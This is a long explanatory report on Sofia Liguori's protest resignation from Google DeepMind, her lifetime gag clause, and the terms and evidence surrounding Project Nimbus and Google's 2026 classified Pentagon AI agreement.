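# Sofia Liguori's protest over Google's military AI contracts and its lifetime gag clause

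## Who is Sofia Liguori, and what did she say?

Sofia Liguori is an Italian research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, on 20 October 2026 in protest at the company's work for the Israeli and US governments. She objected particularly to two contracts. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The Pentagon agreement of April 2026 allows the US Department of War (formerly Defense) to use Google's AI models for classified work. After resigning, Liguori criticised Google in several interviews, although her employment contract forbade her to do so for the rest of her life.

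Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own research group, in April 2023. The lab is still based in London. It builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products (Fortune, 2026). In his message *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the Gemini app's audience at more than 950 million people a month. The lab's position inside Google has shifted as it has come to make a main product as well as do scientific research. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of the lab and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Some employees saw the change as a further loss of standing for what Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called a "once-independent unit". Liguori's complaint starts from the words "benefit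 humanity" in the slogan on Google DeepMind's website, "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

### Protest from the inside

Liguori, who was 32 when she left, had a background in theoretical physics and in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, for video games. She joined DeepMind in May 2023. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that it was "a dream company" with the aura of a place devoted to research. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) gives the longest account of her career. In it, she said that she had never set out to work on the most advanced AI models and that she knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she arrived.

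She worked in the Impact Accelerator, a team that looks for socially useful applications of AI, such as detecting pathogens or making crops hardier. Her own work, none of it military, was on optimal power flow, the calculation grid operators use to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line. The hope was that AI could do this better and so cut both the energy the British grid uses and its carbon emissions.

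Liguori then had a child, and followed the war in Gaza during her maternity leave. She told Breese that she "watched a live-streamed genocide for a year", knowing that her employer had a part in it. She went back to work in August 2025 and soon wrote a letter to her immediate colleagues, which has been seen by openDemocracy, the British news site that first ran Breese's article. "How can we do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus?" she asked. She also told them that Google was officially listed as complicit in genocide, and reminded them that many of the team were mothers.

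In the letter, Liguori appealed to the team's own stated purpose, arguing that if it aimed to do good with AI, trying to stop a genocide was among the best things it could do. She also objected partly to her work on power grids itself, or to how the company used it. She came to describe her job as "building the nice face of the devil", meaning that projects like hers made Google look better than it was. This objection applied even if, as a colleague might fairly have answered, engineers working on power grids have no say over a cloud contract.

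She asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then began posting links to news articles about the project in internal channels. By her account, the company deleted posts that contained the word "genocide" and said they broke internal rules against "aggressive language". Two months after her return, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published leaked documents on the Nimbus contract, which gave her more to post about.

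In April 2026 she joined more than 600 colleagues in a petition to Pichai against classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed the deal anyway. Around this time, while still an employee, she spoke to Bloomberg under her own name. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), she said the company had answered staff concerns by encouraging people to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad". Her public criticism thus began about six months before she resigned, though it was milder then than it later became.

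Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement. She used sick leave and holiday to stay away and never went back, so her campaign from inside the lab lasted about eight months. "I tried to stay and do activism and raise awareness," she told Breese, but the mental toll and her disgust with the company had grown too great.

### The letter and the interviews

Liguori sent her resignation letter, titled "Stay Human", to her colleagues and posted it on her website. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that her last day was 20 October and that she had been on leave since Google signed with the Pentagon. The passages Biddle quotes go well beyond military contracts. Liguori wrote that she no longer expected the lab's technology to do society more good than harm, and that AI that helps to decarbonise grids and protect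 ecosystems belonged to "a fantasy world". She also wrote that racing to deploy agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in present-day society "will definitely be a net evil".

Her position is broader than the headlines about her suggest, and it is possible to accept only parts of it. Someone could share her view of Nimbus and still think AI will do more good than harm, or accept military work in principle and object only to the terms on which Google does it. She also distances herself from researchers who have quit AI labs for fear that AI will one day turn on humanity. In Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026), a 29 October interview, she argued that talk of agents "going rogue" distracts from "a specific human choice" to build AI into military and surveillance systems without red lines.

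The BBC published its interview with her on 21 October, the same day The Intercept published Biddle's article. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report, summarises the BBC's story. Liguori said that she had felt ashamed to work at Google as she realised how hard it was pushing AI into military operations. She said she had lost faith in the values Google professes because of its growing cooperation with the American and Israeli armed forces. She described colleagues who feared retaliation and damage to their careers, and a sense of being watched. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews all its public-sector contracts against its usage policy and its AI Principles (its published rules for its AI), that staff have safe channels for raising concerns, and that its policies forbid retaliation. This general reply neither confirms nor denies her story of the refused meeting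 and the deleted posts.

She also told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticise Google in her lifetime. The reason is a non-disparagement clause, or gag clause, which forbids someone to criticise a company even if the criticism reveals no secret. Press reports have confused this with a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, which forbids someone to reveal secret information. openDemocracy's headline for Breese's *‘Nice face of the devil’* (2026) describes Liguori as "breaking NDA", and the article itself calls the gag clause part of an NDA. The difference matters for Liguori because a former employee who repeats what a newspaper has already printed about Nimbus reveals no secret, but may still breach a gag clause if she does it to condemn Google.

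Liguori told the BBC that the matter was important enough for people to know about, and that talking about facts is not criticising. That argument may cover a statement that Google signed a certain contract on a certain date, but it is harder to apply to the word "complicit", or to her remark to Ette Media that she is "disgusted by Google". She took the risk seriously, telling Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her but that "being sued by Google is different".

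### What she told Ette Media

Antoinette Lattouf, a journalist at the Australian outlet Ette Media, interviewed Liguori for a podcast series about people who have left their former work. The accompanying article, Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), mixes Liguori's statements with the outlet's own. For example, Ette, not Liguori, describes Israel's crimes against humanity as "well-documented". The article contains five claims about Google and what its employees can do.

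Liguori's first charge is that Google was warned about Nimbus before it signed. She says that people inside the company and an outside consultancy told it the contract could facilitate human rights violations, and that Google was advised to withhold AI tools from Israel and write the AI Principles into the contract. This is her most specific charge and the easiest to check against documents, but she cannot have witnessed the events herself, since Google signed in 2021 and she joined two years later.

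The article takes its title from the claim that the public is still unaware of Google's complicity. Ette puts the claim in quotation marks, as though Liguori had said it in those words, but she says nothing like it in the remarks the article quotes. The claim fits her decision to speak out, and she had told the BBC that people ought to know about these matters. Still, it is safer to treat the wording as Ette's summary.

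Liguori sees a general pattern in the contracts of "giving away the technology with no restriction, no safeguards", and of giving away "any monitoring power" as well. Restrictions are rules about what a customer may do with a model, and without monitoring, the supplier cannot tell whether the customer is following them. Taken literally, "no restriction" is an overstatement, because the Pentagon agreement contains wording on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, though how far that wording is binding is a separate question. Ette connects her criticism with a wider thesis, which it paraphrases as saying that AI is more dangerous when it works exactly as designed than when it fails or escapes control. Her remarks to Democracy Now! express a similar view, so the paraphrase is probably fair.

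Her fourth claim is the most sweeping. She says of Google that "No good can be done there," and that no good technology can come from inside "these companies". Her reasons are that she lost motivation and felt her sustainability work had served as "ethics washing". Those are reasons for her to leave, but they don't show that a better method of running a power grid would fail to save energy just because Google had paid for it. One engineer's time at one lab is also weak evidence about a whole industry.

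Her last claim is that "even just a single person" who speaks up and defies the company's rules from within can change something. She urges others to try, because the real limits are often wider than people imagine. This seems to conflict with her previous claim that no good can come from inside Google, but she probably means that building useful technology there is futile, while organising and protesting there can work. She similarly told Breese that she believes in the value of "infighting from the inside". Her own record is mixed. Eight months of letters, posts and petitions changed neither contract, but Google gave ground on the gag clause shortly after her public exit.

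How much she had to do with that concession depends on the order of events, which is easy to get wrong from the Ette article. It is headlined with her "inspiring other employees to fight gag clause" and dated 9 November, when the fight was already largely over. She resigned on 20 October, and the BBC and The Intercept published the next day. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had left DeepMind earlier that month, congratulated her online and added that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts forbade them to criticise the company. Employees then checked their own contracts and found similar lifetime clauses. On 3 November the Washington Post reported on the staff protest; Ette Media cites the paper for a Google executive's assurance that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being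 Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) covered the staff complaint on 5 November, and Breese's article followed on the 6th.

Ette says that Lattouf's conversation with Liguori took place "days" before the Washington Post's report, so probably in late October, but listeners could not hear it until the press had been covering the dispute for nearly a week. The podcast therefore did not inspire the staff. Her resignation and the BBC interview are much better candidates, though Kirsch was pressing the same point at the same time, and the dates alone don't show how much influence each of them had. The article ends with Liguori saying that change is possible "when enough people stand together". Ette places the quote straight after the news of Google's concession but doesn't say when she said it, so it is unclear whether she was commenting on that news.

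### What she saw and what she read

Press reports call Liguori a whistleblower, which suggests an insider with secrets. She knows firsthand what her contract says, what she wrote to her team and how a manager answered her request, and she saw her posts disappear. She can also describe how leaders responded to the staff's worries and how frightened her colleagues were, though most of the people involved have not given their own accounts. openDemocracy saw the team letter, and other employees found the same clause in their own contracts, which supports part of her account. She is so far the only source for the deleted posts.

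Liguori's job, on the electricity grid and in a different department, gave her no view of what Israeli or American forces do with Google's products. She learned of Nimbus after she joined, and what she circulated at work was journalism. Much of what she says about the two contracts had already been published when she resigned, some of it years earlier. Her claims may still be correct, and an engineer at the lab may well be better placed than most readers to judge what a soldier could do with a given AI tool. But her resignation adds no new evidence about how anyone used Google's technology in Gaza, and her charges about that depend on the reporting and leaked documents behind them.

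## What does Google supply to Israel under Project Nimbus?

Under Project Nimbus, the Israeli state rents computers and the software to run on them instead of building its own. Israel's Finance Ministry announced the contract in April 2021 and said it would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others". Google and Amazon share the $1.2 billion contract and provide the services from data centres inside Israel. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, says the contract runs for seven years, though Israel can extend it to up to 23.

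Cloud customers pay for the storage and processing time they use, and can also use ready-made programs, including AI tools. The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022) gave the first public account of the tools in Nimbus, drawing on training documents and videos from a publicly accessible portal for Nimbus users. Google was offering Israel the full range of AI on its cloud platform, including software to detect faces, sort images, track objects and perform "sentiment analysis", which purports to read emotions from pictures, speech and writing. Most of the material was standard training for Google's cloud customers, but it also referred to courses for particular agencies and gave the Ministry of Defense as an example.

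Cloud Vision, one of the tools in the training materials, is a model that Google has already trained to analyse pictures, so customers only have to send it images. It can detect that a picture contains a face, but Google left out face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Another tool, AutoML, helps customers train models on their own data. A government with millions of labelled photographs could in principle use it to build a face recognition model. Customers can also download a finished AutoML model and run it outside the cloud, for instance on a phone or a camera.

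Some of this technology was less capable than it sounds. In one demonstration, Google's software analysed a photo of the entrance to Luna Park, a Sydney amusement park whose gate is a giant grinning face. It assigned 83% confidence to "place of worship" and 64% to "amusement park". When someone at a webinar asked whether Nimbus could help detect whether a person is lying, a Google engineer answered, "In principle: Yes", although according to a broad body of research this kind of lie detection is junk science. AI has improved enormously since 2022, so the old slides are a poor guide to what Israel can rent today. The contract covers any service in the suppliers' catalogues, which probably includes newer models.

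Google tracks how much its customers store and compute so that it can bill them, but it does not need to know what the files contain or what the computing is for, and customers with sensitive data generally don't want it to. "We have no technical capacity to monitor what our customers are doing," a Google employee told The Intercept in 2022. Google can see even less of how a customer uses a downloaded model, because the model can run without Google's machines. Much of this would also apply to a bank or a hospital that rents from Google, but the Nimbus contract is unusual in further limiting what Google can find out and what it may do in response.

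### The terms

Under Nimbus, as Breese notes, neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies, although cloud companies normally keep the right to cut off customers who break their rules. Israel was guarding against boycott campaigns, which it had reason to expect because protests by Google staff in 2018 had ended the company's work on Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. Shortly after the award, when reporters asked whether Google could ever terminate the service, a Finance Ministry lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

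What Israel may do with the service is harder to establish because the terms that apply are secret. Google's ordinary cloud terms forbid uses that violate people's legal rights or can cause death or serious injury. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) compares Google's public assurances about those terms with a 63-page overview of the contract on Israel's procurement website. According to the overview, Israel had "adjusted" the suppliers' service agreements, only the adjusted terms apply, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the catalogue. The Finance Ministry refused to release the adjusted terms, calling them confidential.

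A second document goes further by ruling out "restriction of any kind, including 'permitted use' rules" in the "digital marketplace", a collection of other companies' software that Google hosts for Israeli government users. The document also lets ministries move "vital systems of high sensitivity level" onto the service. These terms apply to the marketplace and may not govern Google's own AI tools.

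Liguori's complaint that Google gives its technology away "with no restriction, no safeguards" is therefore more accurate for Nimbus than for the Pentagon agreement, though still not quite literally true. Israeli law still applies. Israel also agreed to Google's Acceptable Use Policy, a short list of things customers must not do online, and the secret terms could contain other limits. But on this evidence, Google lacks a supplier's usual power to decide that a customer has gone too far and switch the service off.

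### What Google knew before it signed

Google's internal papers support most of Liguori's claim that staff and an outside consultancy warned the company about Nimbus in advance.

The earliest of the papers is an email of 10 December 2020 in which Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, briefed executives on the bid. If Google won, he wrote, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. Du Boulay's concerns were commercial and legal, while a longer assessment from January 2021, three months before the award, dealt with human rights. Parts of that assessment first appeared in the New York Times, and The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) gives a fuller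 account.

The assessment warned that customers could use Google's cloud for "the facilitation of human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and listed damage to Google's reputation among the consequences. It predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, and noted that Google could not restrict what the Defence Ministry or the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet) moved to the cloud. It recommended that Google obtain additional assurances if it went ahead. Google estimated that a purpose-built data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from customers including the army, banks and drug companies. According to the assessment, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract with full knowledge of the risks.

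The consultancy Google hired to vet the deal was Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which advises companies on human rights. The Intercept gives two versions of its advice. Near the top of the article, BSR recommends withholding machine learning and AI "from Israel". Further down, where the article names the firm and describes its advice more closely, the recommendation is to withhold them "specifically from the Israeli military". The second version is probably more accurate. It is also much narrower, since it would have let an Israeli school or tax office use Google's AI. Liguori repeated the broader version.

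She also said the advice was to write the AI Principles into the contract. The Intercept's account of the assessment doesn't mention this. The closest recommendation in it is the call for additional assurances, and it is unclear whether Google ever obtained any.

Google did not follow BSR's main recommendation for long, if at all. By 2022 its full set of AI tools was open to Israeli state customers, including the Defence Ministry. Google probably could not have complied after signing, since the contract forbids it to exclude a government body, so it needed to act on the advice before bidding. By assessing the risks and hiring a critic to help, Google did part of what human rights guidance asks of companies, but the guidance also asks them to act on what they find. In the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an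 international lawyer who reviewed some of the documents, faulted Google for being unable to monitor how Israel uses its tools.

Two internal Google reports, the second written after the award, describe a Classified Team of Google employees with Israeli nationality and security clearances. The team would receive information from the state that it could not share with the rest of the company, so its members may know things about Israel's use of the cloud that Google's leaders don't. According to the January 2021 assessment, the team would also train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills, which Google's cloud business did not then offer any other country.

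Google often cites its Acceptable Use Policy as a safeguard. The second report described a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the policy, since a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". This assessment seems to concern obscene images and computer viruses, not military operations. Where Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the report predicted that the reading most favourable to the customer would prevail.

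### The coded payments

Google's internal reports had also warned that the company would have to resist foreign governments' requests for Israeli data and could not answer some police requests without Israel's approval, which might put it in breach of other countries' laws. In October 2025, a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on leaked Finance Ministry papers, described a more unusual arrangement for dealing with such requests.

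Israeli officials worried that a foreign court might order Google or Amazon to hand over Israel's data and forbid the company to tell anyone. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that they therefore demanded a covert warning. The contract calls it "special compensation", and it became known as the "winking mechanism". After handing over data, the company pays the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels that begins with the dialling code of the country that received it, followed by zeros, so Israel can identify the country from the amount. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations* (2025) gives a range of 1,000 to 9,999 shekels for the payment and a deadline of 24 hours.

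The papers set out an obligation to send coded payments, but they don't prove that Google or Amazon has ever sent one. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* describes the payments in the present tense, as though they were routine. Both companies denied to The Guardian that they evade their legal duties.

Israel's other main demand is more relevant to Liguori's case. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of The Guardian's findings, Google and Amazon cannot suspend or revoke Israel's access even if it violates their terms of use. Microsoft, by contrast, cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Google could not respond to a similar discovery in the same way without breaking its contract. The leak, which comes from the Israeli side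 of the deal, points to the same conclusion as Google's own assessment and the contract overview.

None of these papers records what Israel has done with Google's tools. They are strong evidence about the bargain and about what Google foresaw.

### Google's defence

Google has long answered criticism by saying that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" related to weapons or intelligence. A workload is a computing job or set of jobs that a customer runs on the cloud. Breese dates the statement to "this year", meaning 2026, but the Time article she cites is from 2024, and KQED shows that Google was already using the line by spring 2024, so it isn't a reply to the 2025 leaks or to Liguori.

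The wording also varies. Breese and KQED both quote "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", without the comma that makes ordinary military work a separate item. In this version, Google excludes only sensitive or classified military work. That would fit its internal papers, in which Google expected unclassified work from both the Defence Ministry and Shin Bet and assigned classified work to a separate contract code-named "Natrolite". Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in that contract.

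The statement may be true in this narrow sense, but "directed at" describes Google's intent in designing the service, which doesn't bind the customer. The Israeli announcement of 2021 named the defence establishment as a user, and the marketplace rules allow highly sensitive systems. An army can also do a lot of harm with unclassified data, which may include photographs of people passing a checkpoint. Pichai's answer to Bloomberg in November 2023 was similarly incomplete. He described Nimbus as a request for proposals from the Finance Ministry, which identifies who ran the tender but not who would use the service.

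Google's other defence is that its normal rules apply. A spokesperson told Wired and then Time in the summer of 2024 that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff much the same at a meeting on 30 October that year. This is hard to reconcile with the contract overview, which states that only the adjusted terms apply. When The Intercept asked Google about the discrepancy in December 2024, a spokesperson replied that the company had been "very clear" about the contract and that "Nothing has changed", and declined to discuss the adjusted terms. In May 2025 Google sent The Intercept the same statement in response to detailed questions about its visibility and control. That year the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit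 of whether customers' military and surveillance uses harm human rights, arguing that existing oversight was enough.

### What the army has used

Access to the tools is the easiest part of the case to prove. Biddle (2024), in *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services*, identified the Defence Ministry and the Israeli army as Nimbus customers. Israel's main weapons manufacturers must also buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. Other confirmed customers include Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned arms maker, and the Israel Land Authority, whose duties include allocating land in the occupied West Bank.

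The army has bought more cloud services since the war began. Common Dreams reports that in August 2024 sources told +972 and Local Call of a "dramatic increase" in military purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that Google employees had pushed to give the Defence Ministry more access to AI tools soon after the Hamas attack of October 2023. These reports make it likely that the army uses Google's AI, but they do not identify the operations in which it has done so. The army may also use it for non-combat work, such as running payrolls, warehouses and hospitals.

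The best-known report of Google technology in use in Gaza concerns Google Photos, a free photo service, rather than Nimbus. In March 2024 the New York Times described a programme in which Israeli military intelligence scanned Palestinians' faces, first to search for hostages and later to find anyone with ties to Hamas. The programme used Google Photos and software from Corsight, an Israeli company. Breese conflates this programme with Nimbus. After listing the Nimbus tools, she writes that the ministry "has used these tools" to identify and surveil Palestinians, and cites the Times report as evidence. The Intercept's *Google Won’t Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024) distinguishes Google Photos, a consumer product open to anyone, from Nimbus, a service built for the Israeli state. Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*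 adds that the programme did not appear to involve any direct collaboration with Google.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the army uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos and then used the photo search to look for matches. A Google spokesperson said the product groups similar faces so that users can label them, and "does not provide identities for unknown people". That is correct, but the army supplied the identities itself. The spokesperson declined to say how such use fits with the service's rule against causing "serious and immediate harm to people".

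This programme did lead to specific arrests. In the best-documented case, soldiers detained and beat Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet, after the facial recognition system picked him out. He told the Times that soldiers later called his arrest a "mistake", and they released him without charge. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also classes the two programmes differently in its AI monitor. OECD's *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* (2024) classes the scanning programme as an "incident", meaning that harm has occurred. OECD's *Project Nimbus* (2024) classes the cloud contract as a "hazard", because the article under review documented a credible risk but no confirmed direct harm. These labels rest on press reports rather than investigators' findings, but the distinction between the programmes is correct.

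The most detailed evidence of military use of Nimbus itself concerns Amazon. It comes from an investigation by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham for The Guardian, which appeared on 16 November 2026, a week after the Ette article on Liguori. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the findings. According to the investigation, an army department called Rolling Stone told Amazon in early 2024 that it planned to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for facial recognition. It sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv. The army also moved sensitive intelligence material to Amazon's cloud, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* places those transfers under Project Nimbus. If that is right, at least one of the two Nimbus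 suppliers was handling the kind of work that Google says the project is not directed at.

The department's records include the photographs Palestinians must have taken for identity cards at 16, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026). The army also photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, but nobody has established how many of those pictures were in the upload. The Jerusalem Post reports that the army used Rekognition early in the war to look for hostages and suspected militants, but BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, citing Haaretz, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. The Guardian did not show the documents in its article, which makes the discrepancy harder to resolve. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded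 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not show that Rekognition determined any particular arrest or detention. Amazon's cloud division said it had no "visibility" into what customers run, and the army said it does not comment on contracts or services related to operational needs.

The August 2024 investigation by +972 and Local Call directly links a cloud supplier to air strikes, and that supplier is again Amazon. Sources told the outlets that the army's cooperation with Amazon's cloud division was "particularly close" and had helped "on rare occasions" to confirm aerial assassination strikes in Gaza that would also have killed and injured civilians.

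## What does Google's Pentagon agreement allow?

When Google won its share of Project Nimbus in 2021, its AI Principles still ruled out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. By the time it signed the Pentagon agreement in April 2026, it had dropped both limits.

The principles date from 2018, the year of the Maven protests. In a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons made mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left over the Pentagon agreement, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that these rules led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

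The rules were narrower than they sound. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued that the rules allowed it to sell Gemini to an army, and Nimbus ran for almost four years while they were in force. Still, the rules named things Google would not do, and an employee could check a project against them.

On 4 February 2025 Google announced a revision without the prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the post, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. When an interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on DeepMind's original refusal of military work, he answered that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect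 international law and human rights. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case does not prevent this. Hassabis may be right that Google always weighed benefits against risks, but in 2018 it ruled out some uses, including weapons, without weighing them, and it no longer rules out weapons.

Weighing benefits against harms also requires Google to know what a customer wants the AI for. Sometimes the purpose is clear, as it was in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg reported that Google withdrew from the contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, though Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". Reviewers have much less information under a contract for any lawful purpose, because the customer chooses the purposes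 after Google has signed and has no reason to tell Google what they are.

### How Google came to sign

The Pentagon was already a large user of Gemini. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff built on Google's chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of about three million. Both were for unclassified work. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Turner says the order gave suppliers 180 days, until 8 July, to accept that language.

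Google signed the agreement, which covers classified work, on 27 April, despite the objections of the 600 petitioners. It told Business Insider that the agreement was an amendment to an existing contract. IBTimes UK reports that Reuters valued such deals at up to $200 million for each AI lab.

On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports give seven companies because Oracle joined the list later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the cloud security grades for data classified as secret and for more sensitive material. The department wants AI on these networks to combine data faster and help its forces make decisions in warfighting, intelligence and office work. It cited GenAI.mil, which had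 more than 1.3 million users in five months, as proof of demand.

### The wording, clause by clause

Neither side has published the contract, and its full details are classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes. Most of what the public knows about its wording comes from The Information, an American technology news site, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

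Under the broadest of the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", which covers both drafting a memo and planning an air strike. The government's own lawyers are the first to interpret what counts as "lawful". Turner gives two reasons to find this uncomfortable. First, independent legal experts have described some recent American military actions, such as second strikes on shipwrecked survivors, as potential war crimes, while the Pentagon insists they were legal. Second, Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could draw conclusions about individuals from huge quantities of data, so much of what most people would call mass surveillance may be lawful.

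eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reproduces the contract's main ethical language, which is a single sentence. The parties agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, and that it "should not be used for" either. The sentence then adds the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

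It is unclear whether that qualification applies only to weapons or also to domestic mass surveillance. If it applies only to weapons, the parties disapprove of all domestic mass surveillance. If it applies to both, they disapprove of such surveillance only when nobody properly oversees it, which is a much weaker position. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. The word "domestic" also leaves out everyone outside the United States, including most of the people American intelligence agencies watch.

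Another clause gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The Pentagon may have wanted it partly because of Maven. In March the New York Times reported that some officials feared Google would agree to broad use of its AI and then "bow out again". Israel had addressed the same risk in the Nimbus contract by forbidding its suppliers to cut off services. The reported American clause is narrower, because it covers operational decisions and doesn't settle whether Google could end the contract altogether.

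Finally, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, as Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* also reports. Filters are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A military customer has ordinary reasons to want changes. For example, a commercial filter might block a request that mentions explosives, which would make the product useless to a bomb disposal unit. But the reported duty doesn't appear to be limited to such changes.

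Public statements support some of these reports. The department's announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use", which matches the broad permission. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that the company remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, which nearly matches the wording of the reported sentence. The veto clause and the duty to adjust filters are less certain because they depend on The Information's account, but they are plausible and fit what Hegseth had demanded of every supplier.

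### Why "should not" does not bind

A binding term places a duty on one side, worded clearly enough for a court to tell whether that side has broken it. It also gives the other side a remedy for a breach, such as damages or the right to stop supplying. An example would be "The government shall not use the model to select a target unless an officer has approved that target." A statement of intent records what the parties expect or prefer, with no legal consequence if events turn out otherwise.

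The reported sentence reads like a statement of intent. It describes what the system is for and how people should use it, but it doesn't commit the government to refrain from anything. According to a legal reading in The Decoder, the wording indicates that such uses would be unwelcome but doesn't make them a breach of contract. IBTimes UK therefore overstates the limits Google secured when it reports that the contract "bars" these uses.

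Google could argue that the words "the parties agree" must have some legal effect. But a court would read the sentence in light of the whole contract, and the other reported terms favour the government. Even if "should not" did create a duty, Google would first have to know about a particular operation and then show that the oversight in it fell short of "appropriate".

The sentence may have some value outside court. An officer who wants to resist a reckless project could cite it, and Google could cite it publicly if a scandal broke. Neither use is a safeguard in the sense Liguori means.

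### An officer asks for a target list

Suppose an American intelligence officer has files on forty buildings in a foreign city where enemy commanders may be hiding. Each file contains intercepted calls, drone images and informants' reports. She uses Gemini on a classified network to rank the buildings by how likely each is to house a commander.

The request is for a lawful government purpose if the military operation is lawful. The laws of war allow attacks on enemy commanders, subject to rules that protect civilians. The officer's chain of command and its lawyers decide whether she has followed those rules, and nobody has to ask Google. The agreement's language on domestic surveillance doesn't apply to a foreign city.

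The parties say that targets should not be selected without appropriate oversight, so it matters how the officer handles the list. She might spend an hour checking each file against the original evidence, or approve the top ten in five minutes because the list looks sensible. Or the software might send the top ten straight to a drone unit, under a procedure that a general approved a month earlier. Each arrangement involves a human at some point, and the reported wording does not distinguish between them. The Decoder reports that Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not place a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Since Google has no veto, the department decides in practice what is appropriate.

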